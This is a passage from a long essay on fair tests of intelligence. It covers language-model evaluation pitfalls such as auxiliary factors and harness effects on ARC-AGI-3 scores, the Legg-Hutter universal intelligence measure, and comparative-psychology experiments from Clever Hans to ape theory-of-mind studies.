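In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), French argued that typed answers could reveal even physical differences between the human and the machine. He called the Turing test "too hard and too anthropocentric" for any machine that wasn't a physical, social and behavioural copy of a person.

Turney replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001) that a computer without a body can answer such questions using statistics from a large collection of text. Language models have since made his reply look much stronger. GPT-4.5 has no body, yet Jones and Bergen's interrogators judged it to be the human more often than they chose the actual human. The interrogators mostly made small talk and had no polled ratings to compare its answers with, so they didn't try French's strictest version of the test. Still, living a human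 life seems less necessary for talking like a human than French supposed.

Turney's reply doesn't make the test any fairer. The Martian would still fail, however intelligent she was, while a machine trained on human writing would have an advantage that has little to do with understanding. Avoiding questions about cereal and film stars wouldn't solve the problem, because even Turing's examiner, who asked about comparing someone to a winter's day, assumed familiarity with English winters. An interrogator who asked only questions that a Martian could fairly answer would have little reason to compare the answers with a human's.

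### Failures with another cause

Choosing fairer questions doesn't guarantee a fair result, because a system can fail a reasonable question for reasons unrelated to what the question is meant to test. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a language model's failure on a task always shows that it lacks the competence being tested. An auxiliary factor impairs performance but isn't part of that competence, such as an exam candidate's nerves.

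A simple example comes from Hu and Frank, who wanted to know whether models are sensitive to English grammar. One method is to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better. Another is to check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives better results. Answering the question requires an explicit judgement about grammar, which a speaker can find difficult even if she never confuses "has" and "have".

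Comparing models with people can mislead when the two receive different help. Lakretz and colleagues tested sentences in which other clauses separate a subject from its verb, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." Here "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the nouns "man" and "cabinets" in between. People did better than language models on the hardest sentences. But Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he gave models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better. They also coped with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

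It seems unlikely that the examples taught the models the grammar, since a few sentences are very little to learn nested clauses from. The human participants had also practised. Comparative psychologists try to avoid giving one species practice that another doesn't get.

A dispute about analogies is harder to settle. In one kind of problem, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver must work out what MNO becomes. The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves on two places. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on problems like this. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet. If it begins T, F, Q, A, M, for instance, the same rule turns TFQ into TFM. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

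Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled problems require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly without a tool such as a program they can run. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet. On this account, the models may identify the analogy but still give the wrong answer because they miscount.

That is a reasonable hypothesis, but it needs its own evidence, because a defender could find an excuse for any failure. Researchers could give the model a counting tool, or ask it to count along a shuffled alphabet without any analogy to solve. If it counts well and still gets the analogies wrong, trouble with counting does not explain its errors. If it succeeds once it has help counting, Lewis and Mitchell's results are weaker evidence against analogical reasoning. A sceptic might still reply that people can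 apply a familiar rule to a new alphabet without tools, and that this flexibility is part of what she means by reasoning by analogy. The two sides would then disagree about what the competence includes, as well as what caused the failure.

A model sometimes fails a test only because it needs more computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that could refine its internal state repeatedly before answering. It had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about somebody who made lamps by putting glow sticks into jars and then needed bigger jars. After a few rounds of computation it preferred "jars", but after more rounds it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". Nobody had retrained it or changed the question, so the early answer was poor evidence that it couldn't solve the problem.

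### Competence that works differently

The other bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe, *mechanistic chauvinism*, concerns systems that succeed. It is the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it gets its answers by a method substantially different from the human one. Suppose a model adds correctly, including numbers it has never seen, by a procedure no person uses. Studies of how small networks add suggest that this is realistic. The relevant question is how general and flexible the method is, so its unfamiliarity is no reason to deny that the model can add. Relying on a table of memorised sums would be a reason, because the table can't be applied to new numbers.

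Block made the same distinction when he denied that his lookup table was intelligent but counted Martians with minds quite different from ours as intelligent. Examining how a system works inside is chauvinistic only if one insists that it work the way a human does.

Millière and Rathkopf think human abilities should serve as a template for research, as the philosopher Ali Boyle has suggested, and shouldn't set conditions that every mind must meet. They accept that research has to begin with human abilities, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and language models learn from what humans have written. But researchers can revise the template as they learn how a system works, and may end up with categories that suit machines better than people.

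They also say that whether a model has some competence should be an empirical question. If addition is defined in terms of neurons, no computer can add, and no experiment could show otherwise. They therefore propose to describe competences by the algorithm, regardless of what the system is made of.

This is persuasive for addition, but less so for understanding as Searle conceived it. He thought the material might matter and that setting it aside would leave out what produces understanding. Millière and Rathkopf's proposal gives researchers a fair way to study competence, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that such competence is enough for understanding.

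### One model, two scores

One example of auxiliary factors is from September 2026, when ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes tests for AI systems, reported two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day.

The foundation had described the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player is given unfamiliar games on a grid of coloured cells, without instructions, and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The designers excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and relied only on very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide. French's Martian would have a much better chance on this test than with "Flugly".

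Human performance still determines which games are included and how models are scored. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten human testers completed it. For each level, it compares the number of actions a model takes with the number taken by the median person who finished. If that person needed 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model's score for the level is (10/100)², or 1%. A system that excelled at puzzles no human could solve would get no credit for them. But the foundation has good reason to use people as the standard, because it wants to measure the gap between AI and human-level intelligence.

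Humans can solve every game, but a typical person would probably score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in how its models compare, but the estimate isn't surprising, since many testers didn't finish.

Astra's two scores came from different *harnesses*, the software that passes a model information, keeps records and carries out its choices. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward any visible notes they choose to make. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compresses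 long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

The foundation tested each harness with several settings for reasoning effort, which is roughly how much private working the model does before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
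| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Adapter, are Astra's best results with each and come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from about 36 points to about 80. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did far better with no reasoning effort on the Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. Astra's 62.7% is also the fair figure to compare with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness, though many people used the 99.9% instead.

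OpenAI had described the likely cause in July, after examining GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. The test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it with its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

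If the competence being tested is working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, losing one's reasoning after every move is an auxiliary factor. This loss may also explain why Astra did worse on the Standard harness with low effort than with none. A model that can't reason privately may do more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. But ARC Prize holds that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness by choosing for itself what to write down. If good note-taking is part of the competence, a low Standard score reveals a real weakness.

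So a score on this test reflects the combination of a model, a harness and an effort setting. ARC Prize now publishes both figures, reasoning that they bear on different questions. The Adapter result is better evidence of whether Astra can work out unfamiliar rules. The Adapter also brings the model's conditions closer to those of the human testers in one respect, since they remembered their own reasoning between moves. With the Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

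A harness can also supply some of the reasoning. In early trials for *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers built harnesses for three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. This uneven gain suggests that the designers had supplied a strategy that suited only some games. Astra's Adapter is a better example of removing an obstacle, because its memory features are not specific to these games and it helped on nearly all of them.

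### A measure without humans in it

Both ARC Prize scores depend on how many moves people need. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without referring to people at all. They began with an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

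Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

Here π is the *agent*, which can be any rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. An *environment*, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum covers every environment whose behaviour a computer could in principle calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(μ,π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) therefore halves an environment's weight for every extra bit. Υ(π), the agent's *universal intelligence*, is the weighted total.

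One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward, climbing earns none, and sliding down on the next turn earns sixteen times what resting would earn on that turn. An agent that considers only its next reward will rest forever. To do better, it has to give up a small reward now for a larger one later, but it doesn't need language, culture or a human body.

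The formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it can only play chess. A crude learner that records which actions have led to reward would score higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the best action. Nobody could build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Hutter offered the formula as a definition of intelligence that practical tests might approximate.

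Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter note that 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, and take this to show that using Occam's razor is part of being intelligent. The preference is sensible, but this support for it comes from tests that people designed for people. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

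### Who decides what is simple

The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it, so to define K, one has to choose a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program.

Consider just two environments. On one reference machine, the first has a complexity of 3 bits and the second 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second. Agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0. Their scores are:

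- A: 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/32 ≈ 0.116
- B: 0.5 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/32 ≈ 0.094

A is more intelligent. Now suppose that another reference machine reverses the two complexities:

- A: 0.9 × 1/32 + 0.1 × 1/8 ≈ 0.041
- B: 0.5 × 1/32 + 1.0 × 1/8 ≈ 0.141

B is now much more intelligent, although neither agent's behaviour has changed. By contrast, measuring height in metres instead of feet doesn't change who is taller.

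There is a limit to how much the choice of reference machine can matter. A program can make one machine imitate another, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to any environment's complexity. But even a 20-bit program allows an environment's weight to shrink by a factor of about a million. Although 20 bits is a small part of a very complex environment's total, such environments hardly affect the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though nearly all environments are more complex than that.

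*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports that, in the worst case, the choice of reference machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on its performance in any single environment we like. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, however foolish. They construct a reference machine that gives great weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent obeys the rule, but gives no reward ever again once it disobeys. This can bring the score of an agent that follows the rule as close as one likes to the maximum, and AIXI's as close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter called the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

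A defender can reply that nobody would choose such a contrived machine. Legg and Hutter had suggested using a very simple one, for instance one with a limited number of internal states, and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution. Counting states is a reasonable convention, but someone has to decide that it is the right way to measure simplicity.

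Another reply is to trust only comparisons that don't depend on the weights. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, it has the higher score on any reference machine. But this test can rarely rank two agents, because for almost any pair, some environment penalizes the better agent's first move.

Legg and Hutter claimed that their measure is "in no way anthropocentric" and that it depends on no subjective criteria. The second claim is harder to defend, because a person has to choose the reference machine. That choice doesn't by itself make humans the standard, and it could even favour agents very unlike us. But humans would become the standard if researchers kept adjusting the machine until the tasks people find easy counted as simple, or until people scored as well as expected.

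### One task, many interfaces

A definition that nobody can calculate also has to be turned into a test that a particular creature can take. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, and David Dowe of Monash University have worked on this under the name *universal psychometrics*, the evaluation of cognitive abilities in any kind of subject. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) propose defining a task abstractly, as an information-processing problem, and then presenting it through whatever interface suits the subject. For example, the reward might be food for an animal and a number for a program.

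The case of Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, illustrates the importance of the interface. People assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. Her intelligence hadn't changed, but until then nobody had given her a way to show it.

On their account, a fair interface neither adds nor hides information about the task. The Standard harness arguably broke this rule by hiding the model's earlier reasoning, while a harness with a built-in strategy would break it by giving away part of the solution. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also conclude that a more universal test has to look for the subject's best performance across many configurations. Such a search protects someone like Allatt, but the more interfaces researchers try, the more carefully they have to check that none of them does part of the task for the subject.

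Researchers used a prototype intelligence test to give people and fairly simple learning programs the same exercises through different interfaces. The people didn't clearly do better than the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo inferred that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly", and gave several possible reasons, including its simple patterns and lack of social behaviour.

Those are real defects, but researchers might not have looked for them so readily if people had won. Legg and Hutter had been willing to consider that humans might not have much universal intelligence compared with some learning algorithms, because human brains are so specialised for human senses. People are our clearest example of intelligence, so it is hard to accept a test on which a simple program equals a person. It is reasonable to check a new test on people, as one might check a new thermometer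 in boiling water. But if researchers correct the test whenever humans do badly, they can't use it to find out whether humans are less intelligent than we thought.

### Scores and understanding

Even a perfectly species-neutral score might not measure understanding. Legg and Hutter replied to Searle that if understanding has no measurable effect on performance, they have no practical interest in it and aren't sure how to define it. If it does have an effect, then Υ, which covers performance in every well-defined situation, partly measures it. They gave a similar answer about Block's lookup table, which would count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough, however absurd its method.

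This is consistent, but it won't satisfy Searle, who thought two systems could behave identically when only one of them understood. It also won't satisfy Block, who, without appealing to consciousness, distinguished working out an answer from looking it up. If we treat tests as evidence, a high score could still be good evidence of understanding, for the reason Shieber gave about long conversations. Legg and Hutter's formula goes further and makes the score the definition, so under it we can't ask whether an agent scored well without understanding.

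Even if understanding is an ability, it is usually *of* something, such as a notice about the water, a sonnet or the rules of a game, while Υ combines performance in all environments into one number. A bat may know exactly how to catch moths and do badly in nearly every other environment. Its low total would correctly measure its general intelligence, but it wouldn't tell us whether the bat understands where the moth is.

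## Animal minds: from analogy to experiment

Researchers who study animals usually ask about something narrower than general intelligence, such as whether a cat understands a latch or whether a chimpanzee knows what a rival has seen. For well over a century, they have tried to answer these questions by imagining themselves in the animal's place and by testing what it does.

### Romanes's cat and Morgan's dog

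George Romanes, a protégé of Charles Darwin, wanted to show that human minds had evolved from animal ones. In *Animal Intelligence* (1882), he collected reports of clever behaviour in creatures from amoebas to apes, mostly chance observations. He interpreted them by applying the argument from analogy to animals. His coachman's cat, for example, had learned to open a door by jumping up to the handle and pressing the latch. Romanes supposed that the cat had watched people open the door and reasoned that a paw could do what a hand did.

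Conwy Lloyd Morgan, often called the founder of comparative psychology, at first doubted that there could be a science of animal minds. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds*, describe his complaint about a report on an orangutan. The animal had untied three knots in a rope that was too short to reach a key, and the witness wrote that it had recognised "the nature of the obstacle to his desires". Morgan objected that the witness had seen the untying but only inferred the recognition, and that another witness might not have drawn the same inference. We can check a guess about a person's thoughts by talking to her, but we can't do this with an orangutan. In 1886, Morgan therefore advised naturalists to study what animals do rather than their motives.

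By 1894 Morgan had become more hopeful. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, he argued that all knowledge of other minds comes from a *double induction*. The psychologist studies her own mind by introspection and the animal's behaviour by observation, in each case forming hypotheses and checking them against further evidence. She then interprets the behaviour in terms of what she has learned about her own mind. Morgan thought people who claimed to read an animal's mind directly from its behaviour were relying on their own minds without noticing, and so did it badly.

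Morgan illustrated the danger with a chronometer that can reason but can study other timepieces only from outside. Knowing nothing of weights and pendulums, it would assume that they all run on a mainspring. If it could open the other cases, it would find some works much like its own, but a kitchen clock would look so different that it would refuse to give an opinion. Morgan thought insects were like the kitchen clock, and he limited his book to the higher vertebrates.

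He also thought that inferences about other people become less reliable the more those people differ from the psychologist. But he took "the civilised mind" as his standard and described people from other cultures as less reflective and less consistent. If he couldn't make sense of their beliefs, he might have known too little about how they lived. A judge using double induction alone can't tell whether the other person's thinking is inconsistent or the judge doesn't know enough to understand it.

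Morgan is best known for a rule now called *Morgan's Canon*, which forbids interpreting an animal's behaviour in terms of higher psychological processes if lower ones can fairly explain it. His fox terrier, Tony, shows why he wanted such a rule. Tony could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him from the beginning, when he pushed his head through the railings at various places and sometimes lifted the latch by accident. Tony took about three weeks to learn to go straight to the right place. A visitor who saw only the result might have thought that he understood latches.

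Morgan defended his Canon on evolutionary grounds, though people often describe it as a preference for simple explanations. He argued that evolution develops different faculties to different degrees in different species, so an animal may completely lack a faculty that humans have, and nobody should assume that it has that faculty without good evidence. He admitted that "the dog reasoned it out" is often the simpler explanation, but replied that the simplest explanation need not be true. He added that the Canon allows a higher interpretation if there is independent evidence that the animal is capable of the higher process.

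The Canon protects against anthropomorphism but not against the opposite mistake. If an animal reasons, but nobody has devised a test that only a reasoning animal would pass, a researcher who follows the Canon will treat the animal as though it doesn't reason.

### Puzzle boxes and a counting horse

Edward Thorndike, then a graduate student in New York, thought anecdotes were misleading partly because people choose which ones to tell. Dogs often get lost, he pointed out, and nobody writes to a scientific magazine about it, but everyone hears about the dog that finds its way home from Brooklyn to Yonkers. In 1898, he published experiments on cats in puzzle boxes. He shut a hungry cat in a crate with food outside and timed how long it took to open the door by, for instance, pulling a loop or pressing a lever. Then he put the cat back and timed it again.

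One cat took 160 seconds to escape from a simple box on its first attempt and 7 seconds on its twenty-fourth, and its times fell unevenly in between. Thorndike argued that a cat that had worked out what the loop did would have gone straight to it from then on. He concluded that the cats tried all sorts of movements, and that successful movements gradually became more likely because food followed them. Cats that had watched another cat escape did no better, which counts against Romanes's account of the coachman's cat.

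This was strong evidence about how the cats learned to open the boxes, but weaker evidence about whether cats can ever understand a mechanism. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler later objected that the cats couldn't see how the loop was connected to the bolt. A person in the same box might also have had to try things at random.

A few years later, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans became famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher, believed he had taught the horse to calculate. Hans could also answer strangers when von Osten was away, and in 1904 a commission of experts found no trickery.

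The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. In some trials, for example, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number to Hans, who had to add them, so neither man knew the sum. In others, Pfungst used blinders and screens to block Hans's view. Hans was right about nine times in ten when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. If either condition was missing, he was right less than one time in ten.

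Pfungst found that Hans began tapping when questioners leaned forward very slightly to watch his hoof. When Hans reached the correct number, they relaxed, their heads moved up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst could make Hans start and stop by moving his own head in this way, without asking a question. He then played the part of the horse, tapping with his hand while people concentrated on a number. He could usually tell when to stop, and 23 of the 25 people made the same movement without knowing it.

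Hans had passed a public test in front of experts, but the test couldn't distinguish a horse that calculates from one that watches people. Pfungst's trials could, because the two explanations predicted different results when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. The trials also showed that Hans could detect movements that the spectators and even the questioners had missed, an ability nobody had been looking for.

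### Begging from someone who can't see

In 1978, the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states, such as wanting or knowing, to others. One of the simplest cases is understanding that someone else can see something.

Povinelli and Eddy (1996), in *What young chimpanzees know about seeing*, reported 15 studies with chimpanzees and preschool children. Their seven young chimpanzees were used to holding out a hand to people to beg for food. In the tests, they could beg from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. For example, one person wore a blindfold over her eyes and the other wore one over her mouth, or one had a bucket over her head and the other held a bucket on her shoulder. The chimpanzees chose correctly when one person faced them and the other had her back turned. In most of the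 other tests, they begged from each person about equally often, although they had worn buckets and blindfolds themselves. Young children did much better.

Daniel Povinelli extended Hyslop's warning about like effects to chimpanzees, concluding that similar behaviour in two species doesn't justify inferring a similar mental cause. When a chimpanzee holds out a hand to a person facing it, observers naturally suppose that it wants the person to see, but on Povinelli's view the gesture's similarity to a human one doesn't justify that inference.

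In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) describe how the inference could go wrong. Under their *reinterpretation hypothesis*, the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could already sort behaviour into abstract categories, such as "threat display", and predict what would follow. Humans then evolved a second system that also explains the same behaviour by mental states. The two species would still behave very similarly, and humans would automatically interpret both in terms of mental states. Povinelli and Vonk think close kinship is no reason to reject the hypothesis, since some bats use echolocation while their closest living relatives don't.

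### Competing for food

The begging tests may have been unnatural for chimpanzees, who often compete for food but rarely have to ask a stranger for help. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues therefore had chimpanzees compete with each other. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one waited in rooms on opposite sides of a third, which contained two pieces of food. In some trials, both animals could see one piece, but only the subordinate could see the other. Dominant chimpanzees take any food they can see.

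The subordinates went more often for the piece that only they could see. They might have been avoiding whatever the dominant moved towards, so the researchers gave them a small head start and made them choose before the dominant came in. They still preferred the hidden piece. After further experiments, Povinelli and a colleague suggested that subordinates might instead feel safer eating near a barrier. However, in one of the original tests the barrier was transparent, and the subordinates didn't treat food behind it as hidden.

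A later version tested whether the subordinate remembered what the dominant had seen. An experimenter put food in one of two cups while the subordinate watched, and sometimes the dominant watched too. Subordinates were more willing to approach the food when the dominant hadn't seen where it went, or when a different dominant, who had seen nothing, replaced the first.

Povinelli and Vonk objected that a rule about behaviour could explain all this. A subordinate might think, "Joe was there and facing the food, so he will probably go after it. Mary wasn't, so she probably won't." It needn't think that Joe *knows* anything. They argued that further controls of the same kind wouldn't help. To infer that Joe saw the food, a chimpanzee must first notice that he was facing it, and noticing this is already enough to predict what he will do.

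### One concept or many rules

The usual reply is that separate rules can't explain the variety of chimpanzee behavior. Call (2001), for instance, argued that a mechanism based on cues is inadequate and that one based on knowledge fits the data better. One of his examples was that chimpanzees take into account whether the other animal is looking when they choose visual gestures, but not when they choose gestures that make a noise.

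The psychologist Andrew Whiten developed a version of this argument using *intervening variables*, internal states that link what an animal observes to what it does. Suppose a chimpanzee responds appropriately to four kinds of evidence about what a rival can see and has four ways of acting on it. Separate rules linking each kind of evidence to each action would require 4 × 4 = 16 links. If all the evidence instead affects one internal state, which guides every action, only 4 + 4 = 8 links are needed. The difference grows with the number of situations, so if chimpanzees quickly respond well to new combinations, an internal state becomes the better explanation.

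This is a good argument against a long list of unrelated rules, but Povinelli and Vonk never claimed that chimpanzees have only such a list. They accept that chimpanzees have internal representations, but deny that anyone has shown that these represent mental states. A single internal state could represent "has had a clear line of gaze to the food" instead of "has seen the food", and it would save just as many links.

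The remaining disagreement depends partly on what counts as understanding seeing. Povinelli and Vonk require the chimpanzee to attribute an *experience* of seeing to others. Someone who thinks understanding is an ability might say a chimpanzee understands seeing if it can work out what others have a clear view of, remember it, and use it in unfamiliar situations. On that view, the competition experiments are already fairly good evidence of some understanding.

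Povinelli and Vonk proposed an experiment that might satisfy them. A chimpanzee plays with two buckets and finds that she can see through the blue one but not the red one. She then meets two people wearing the buckets over their heads. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she can't be following a rule she learned from watching others, because she has never seen anyone behave with these buckets on. She would have to use her own experience to work out what somebody else can see.

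This would test whether a chimpanzee can judge another individual by her own experience. The experimenters would look at what she begs for and from whom, so they wouldn't have to imagine themselves in her place.

### Where apes look

A harder question is whether apes understand that others can hold false beliefs. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) found that chimpanzees in a competitive game took account of whether a rival knew where food was, but not of whether the rival had a false belief about its location.

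Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, used a response that is easier for apes to give. They showed videos to 41 apes (19 chimpanzees, 15 bonobos and 7 orangutans) and recorded where they looked. In one video, a man watches someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While the man is away, the costumed figure moves to the other haystack and then leaves altogether. The man then returns to search. The researchers measured which haystack the apes looked at before he got there.

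In the first experiment, 20 of the 29 apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where the man would wrongly expect to find his opponent. In the second, which used an object hidden in boxes, 17 of 22 did so. The first result could fairly easily have occurred by chance, but the second was less likely to be due to chance. Since the hidden figure or object had left the scene, the apes weren't just looking where they themselves thought it was.

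A behavioural rule can explain this result too, because people usually look for things where they last saw them. *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) therefore combined the eye-tracking method with the idea behind the bucket test. Some apes first learned that a barrier was opaque, while others learned that they could see through one that looked the same from a distance. They then watched a man stand behind such a barrier while an object was moved. Only the apes with experience of the opaque barrier tended to expect him to search where the object had been.

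This comes close to what Povinelli and Vonk asked for. A sceptic can still say that the apes learned which barriers block a line of gaze and then applied a rule they already had about where people search. That is possible, but the rule now has to include information about what the person can see, which the ape could get only from its own experience. Chimpanzees have also failed a version of the test that used buckets with opaque and see-through visors, so the evidence from this kind of experiment is mixed.

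Eye tracking raises a separate worry. The 2016 study adapted a method designed for human infants, and *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* failed to reproduce an influential infant result. The infants didn't anticipate what the person would do even when they didn't need to consider her beliefs, so their failure doesn't show that they can't understand beliefs. The researchers also said that the failed replication doesn't cancel positive results from other primates. Still, there is less reason to rely on the ape results alone if a similar method works poorly with infants.

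### Three bonobos and an ignorant partner

Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether apes would help a partner who lacked information. The subjects were three male bonobos, including Kanzi, well known for communicating with people using symbols. A bonobo watched one experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A second experimenter, the partner, sat opposite behind a barrier, which had a window in some trials and was solid in others. After someone removed the barrier, the partner looked over the cups, wondered aloud where the food was, and waited ten seconds. The bonobo got the food if the partner found it.

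Each bonobo had 24 trials with each barrier. The odds that a bonobo would point were about 3.5 times as high when the partner hadn't seen the food being hidden (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 8). The bonobos also pointed about 1.5 seconds sooner in those trials, and usually at the right cup. One of them, Nyota, took part in a further test and pointed less when no partner was there, which suggests he wasn't just reaching for the food.

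The sample was very small. Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, told Michigan Public (2025) that the study was valuable but that she would like to see it repeated with more individuals. She said the effect was present in "at least two of three bonobos".

The linguist Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, argued that rewards could explain the result. In practice trials, the bonobos learned that a partner who had seen the food being hidden would give it to them even if they didn't point. When he hadn't seen it, he would find the food in only about a third of trials unless they pointed. Townrow and Krupenye had found no sign that the bonobos learned during the experiment, which makes it less likely that they picked up this difference in rewards during the test. But long before the experiment, they might have learned that pointing gets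 results from people.

Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, objected that a bonobo could succeed without representing the partner's ignorance. If a witch chained you up in a dungeon and left the key outside the window, you would bang on the window when a stranger passed and point to the key, even if you had no idea what he knew. A bonobo might similarly expect a partner who has seen the food to find it, and make no prediction about one who hasn't.

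To test this, Royka and Santos suggest checking whether bonobos have definite expectations about ignorant people. For example, a bonobo that understands ignorance should be surprised if someone who didn't see where an object was hidden goes straight to the right one of 50 places. In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye agree that their experiment can't rule out the objection by itself, and they welcome the test. They prefer their own explanation because it fits better with other evidence that apes can keep track of beliefs.

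The dungeon example itself relies on self-projection. Royka and Santos asked what would make *them* point, and thought of a possibility the original researchers hadn't tested. They then proposed an experiment to test whether it is true of bonobos.

### Which humans, and under what conditions

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that sceptics often compare animals with an idealised human, holding them to a standard that people don't meet either. He calls this *anthropofabulation*, combining anthropocentrism with confabulation, which here means making up flattering stories about ourselves. For instance, people judge what others see from their faces, eyes and position, yet a sceptic might insist that a chimpanzee understands seeing only if it thinks about mental states independently of any observable cue.

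People often fail to use the theory of mind they have. In an experiment by Boaz Keysar and colleagues, adults moved objects around a set of shelves at another person's request. They knew that this person couldn't see one of the objects, yet most reached for it at least once when it matched her description. Nobody concludes from this that the adults don't understand seeing, but a sceptic might well have concluded that about chimpanzees if they had made the same mistake.

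Buckner's point doesn't show that chimpanzees think about minds as people do. Unlike chimpanzees, people can say what they think others see and believe. But a fair comparison should use what people do on the same task. When Povinelli and Vonk suppose that humans have a second system for representing mental states, they rely partly on introspection, which psychologists also have reason to treat with caution.

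A *species-fair comparison* must also give each species a reasonable chance to show what it can do. In many studies, a human tests both the children and the chimpanzees, so only the chimpanzees have to interpret another species. *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged* (Melis, Rossano and colleagues, 2026) examines one possible result of this unfairness. Human infants understand by about 14 months that a helpful person is pointing to a hidden toy, but decades of similar tests with apes had given negative results, and many researchers concluded that chimpanzees don't understand cooperative communication.

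Melis and colleagues tested nine chimpanzees. When the experimenter called the chimpanzees' names and made the sounds chimpanzees make about food, they could use her pointing to find the food. In an otherwise closely matched condition without those sounds, they couldn't. So inattention seems to be at least part of the reason for the earlier failures. The experiment doesn't establish that the chimpanzees understood why she was pointing, since an attentive animal might simply search in the direction of an arm.

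Apes can do well in cooperative tests as well as competitive ones. Grueneisen, Duguid and colleagues (2017), in *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions for cooperators and competitors*, found that chimpanzees and bonobos made their choices more or less visible depending on whether a partner was cooperating or competing with them, and did particularly well when cooperating. Making a test fair to a species therefore takes more than having animals compete for food. Researchers have to find out which conditions matter, and check that a helpful change doesn't also give away the answer.

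### Putting imagination to work

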